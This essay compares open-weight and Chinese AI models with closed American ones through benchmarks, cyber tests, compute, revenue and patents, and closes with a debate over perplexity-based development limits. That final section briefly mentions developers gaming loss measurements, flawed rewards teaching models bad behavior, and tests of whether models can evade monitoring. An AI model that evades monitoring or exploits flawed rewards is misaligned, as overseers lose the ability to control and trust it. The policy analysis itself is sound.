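Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the smallest current estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, about three months. It compares the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with the best closed models available to the public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks in one index. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked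 fourth on the company's overall assessment in October, 3 points behind the best American model.

The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for earlier Chinese models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so it has narrowed.

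| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five areas, some tests held out | about 8 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

Much of the spread in lag estimates comes from the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, finds DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind the first closed model with the same score. CAISI's figure for the same model is eight months.

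A gap in months also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Epoch AI equates its four-month gap with 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. If the leaders sped up to 4 points a month, the same 8-point gap would equal only two months, even though the model behind had not caught up.

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, compared better with American models in front-end coding (programming the part of a website that visitors see) than in hacking. In July 2026 it passed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that it had "all but erased" the American lead. A week after the model's release, the British and American institutes published their own tests of its hacking skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*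 (2026) reports that the best American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

A developer can also choose to have such a gap. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the upgraded Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Such limits would not explain the July results, because the institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But newer models may score low on hacking tests partly because their developers limited them.

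### Why open against closed is not China against the United States

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is different from comparing China with the United States. News reports often treat the two as the same because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. But Raschka calculates that even the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed leaders in December 2026. Companies with the strongest models tend to keep them closed, and a Chinese company may do the same.

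American companies also have unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. At 2 points a month, the difference equals three to four months of progress, if the two versions of the index have similar scales. The real gap between the leading laboratories could therefore be about twice Raschka's estimate, or less than that if Moonshot or DeepSeek also has a better unreleased model.

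Running the best Chinese model of any kind and the best American one on the same held-out tests would compare the countries more directly. CAISI's evaluation comes close to this, and its estimate is at the upper end of the range.

### Chips and data centers

A government that wanted to inflate its count of AI chips would have to buy more of them. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 100,000 extra chips would cost $3 billion, and the country would have the chips. But it could leave them idle, so the amount of computing that developers use is a better indicator than the number of chips installed. Large data centers are also hard to conceal, because their buildings and power lines show up in satellite images and permits.

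Single chips are easier to hide. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so anyone who evades them has a reason to keep quiet. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate on December 3, 2026 that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang maintains Nvidia complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Lawmakers plan to keep investigating.

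This error understates China's capability, whereas patent padding overstates it. If a dealer in a third country ships chips on to China, sales records count them as the third country's, and China's stock looks too small. The same happens when a Chinese developer rents chips in a foreign data center. An analyst who discounts China's patents for padding but takes its recorded chips at face value would underestimate its capability.

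The computing used to train a single model is a weaker indicator than a country's total computing power. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of its Claude models of that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was less than outsiders had often guessed. Better algorithms made this possible. The company still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments and synthetic data use a lot of it.

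California and New York also use the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> to decide which models fall under their AI safety laws, so a developer can avoid obligations by staying just below it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have had that motive, because since June 2026 it has argued for a threshold ten times lower.

### Revenue, licensing income and talent

Customers rarely pay for a model that doesn't work, so developers' revenue is good evidence that their products are useful. Sales between related companies can inflate revenue, as with startups, but auditors of listed companies look for such sales. Revenue understates the usefulness of models that developers give away. Any American cloud company can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, sell access to it and keep the money, which counts as American revenue even though the model is Chinese.

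Prices distort the comparison too. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini were about equally capable, but DeepSeek's model cost anywhere from 53 percent less to 41 percent more, depending on the benchmark. When a developer halves its prices and sells the same amount, its revenue falls by half although its model is no worse. Measuring paid use, such as the number of words customers pay a model to produce, avoids this problem. But developers usually report it themselves and can raise it with discounts. Use by foreign customers is the most informative, because Chinese developers face little competition at home from OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their services in China.

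Licensing income from abroad has a similar advantage over patent counts, since a foreign company has to decide that Chinese technology is worth paying for. People's Daily reports that China earned 49.87 billion yuan in intellectual property fees in the first half of 2026, 44.3 percent more than a year earlier.

That income covers all fields, however, and a few deals can shift it. In March 2026, the drug company Sino Biopharmaceutical licensed a new medicine to France's Sanofi for up to $1.53 billion, or roughly 10 billion yuan. Buyers normally pay only part of such a sum at signing, but the full amount would equal about two thirds of the increase. Companies can also charge their own foreign subsidiaries for technology, often for tax reasons. The published total is not broken down by field or by whether the buyer is independent, so it cannot be used to assess AI.

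Talent counts depend on what the analyst means by a country's researchers. If 100 leading AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 60 now work there and 40 in the United States, China has 100 by training and 60 by workplace. The count by training is better for judging a country's universities and the pool of researchers it might attract back, while the count by workplace is better for judging what it can build now.

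Raising either number means educating people or persuading them to move, which is slow and expensive. A country can inflate the number more cheaply by giving a famous researcher abroad a part-time title, so that both countries can claim the same person. The count also depends on how "leading" is defined. If an analyst picks the leading researchers by their papers, the count has the same problems as paper counts and misses people at companies that have stopped publishing.

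### From inflated patents to weak capability

An inflated indicator provides little evidence of either strength or weakness, so the inference some readers make from China's inflated patent counts to weakness in AI doesn't follow.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst starts out thinking that a country is equally likely to be strong or weak in AI. Without subsidies, 80 percent of strong countries and 20 percent of weak ones would have a high patent count, so a high count raises the chance that the country is strong from 50 to 80 percent. Then the analyst learns that the country pays for patents, and that with such payments 90 percent of both strong and weak countries have a high count. The chance returns to 50 percent because a high count is now equally likely in either case. It does not fall to 20 percent, as it would if the country had a low count without subsidies.

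Inflated patent counts could be evidence of weak AI capability if weak countries were more likely to subsidize patents. If they were twice as likely to do so as strong ones, learning that a country subsidizes patents would lower the probability that it is strong from 50 to 33 percent. Within China, the pattern was closer to the opposite, since several of the first regions to offer subsidies were rich and had many engineers. Subsidies might also weaken research itself, but the loss of productivity growth in Cao and colleagues' model is far too small and uncertain to show that a country's AI is weak.

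*The Innovation Mirage*, published in Mises Wire by a US free-market institute, makes a more careful case. It accepts that Chinese technology has improved, but argues that models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi may show strength in only a narrow part of the economy, and that patents are a better guide to innovation as a whole. It relies on Boeing and colleagues' finding that the average Chinese patent became less important, and on two studies of patents granted in the United States. In the first, on display technology, later patents cited Japanese patents more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and South Korean patents 1.6 times as often. In the second, only two of 22 Chinese manufacturing industries narrowed their gap with the world's leaders.

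This evidence is better than a raw count because American examiners approved the patents and the display study removed self-citations. But it mostly concerns whether Chinese industry in general is inventive, and a country can have mediocre patents in most of manufacturing and still build very good language models. The two industries that caught up were computers and electronics, and electrical equipment, which are the closest to AI, according to the article.

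Chinese AI capability is somewhat narrow. DeepSeek V4 Pro did well in mathematics and science but poorly on hacking and unfamiliar puzzles, and Kimi K3 was excellent at writing website code but much weaker at hacking. Open models also trail by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Yet even the less favorable estimates put Chinese models level with American ones from less than a year earlier, and a country with weak AI would not be that close on tests its developers hadn't seen.

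The strength also extends across several companies. After testing an earlier Kimi model, released in November 2025, CAISI described "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies building models near the domestic frontier. According to the analysis of Artificial Analysis scores, Z.ai and MiniMax, like DeepSeek and Moonshot, release models close behind the leaders.

### Perplexity as a limit

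Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was little known outside AI when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a new use for it in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity. They could agree on common limits based partly on it, and not cross one until they could better understand and monitor their models.

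To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next (in practice, to each word or piece of a word):

loss = −average of ln(probability)

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

If the model gives every correct word a probability of 25 percent, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were always guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. Developers usually measure both after pretraining, when a model has learned from a large body of text, but before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers.

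Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate the way MMLU did, and is available before the later stages of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR, who called it a natural metric for limits. Mowshowitz agrees that it is useful but notes that the result depends on the test text and on how a model splits words into pieces. This makes perplexity hard to compare between companies, and even harder to compare between countries.

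Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
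|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes in a post that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Kaplan's second objection is that pretraining loss is easy to game. Under a limit, a developer gains by making its model look worse, the reverse of what a patent applicant wants. According to 机器之心, the developer could change how training slows down at the end, add a second training goal, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Each would raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because no customer buys a model for its pretraining loss. The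 third objection, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also covers, is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models bad behavior.

Few people had a reason to distort perplexity while companies used it only for internal research. Limits based on perplexity would create one, just as filing targets did for patents. A developer has to train a better model to get a lower loss on text the model has never seen, but it can easily raise the loss to stay under a limit. Perplexity could therefore be a fairly good indicator of progress today and a poor one once limits depend on it.

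Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would add scores for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. The argument for scoring finished models is that a company could look weak only by selling a worse product or lying about it. This works for models on sale, but is less convincing for internal models, which have no customers and which the limits are largely meant to cover. Anthropic also calculates its version of the index itself, testing Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones. Outsiders would have to test the internal models directly, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies.
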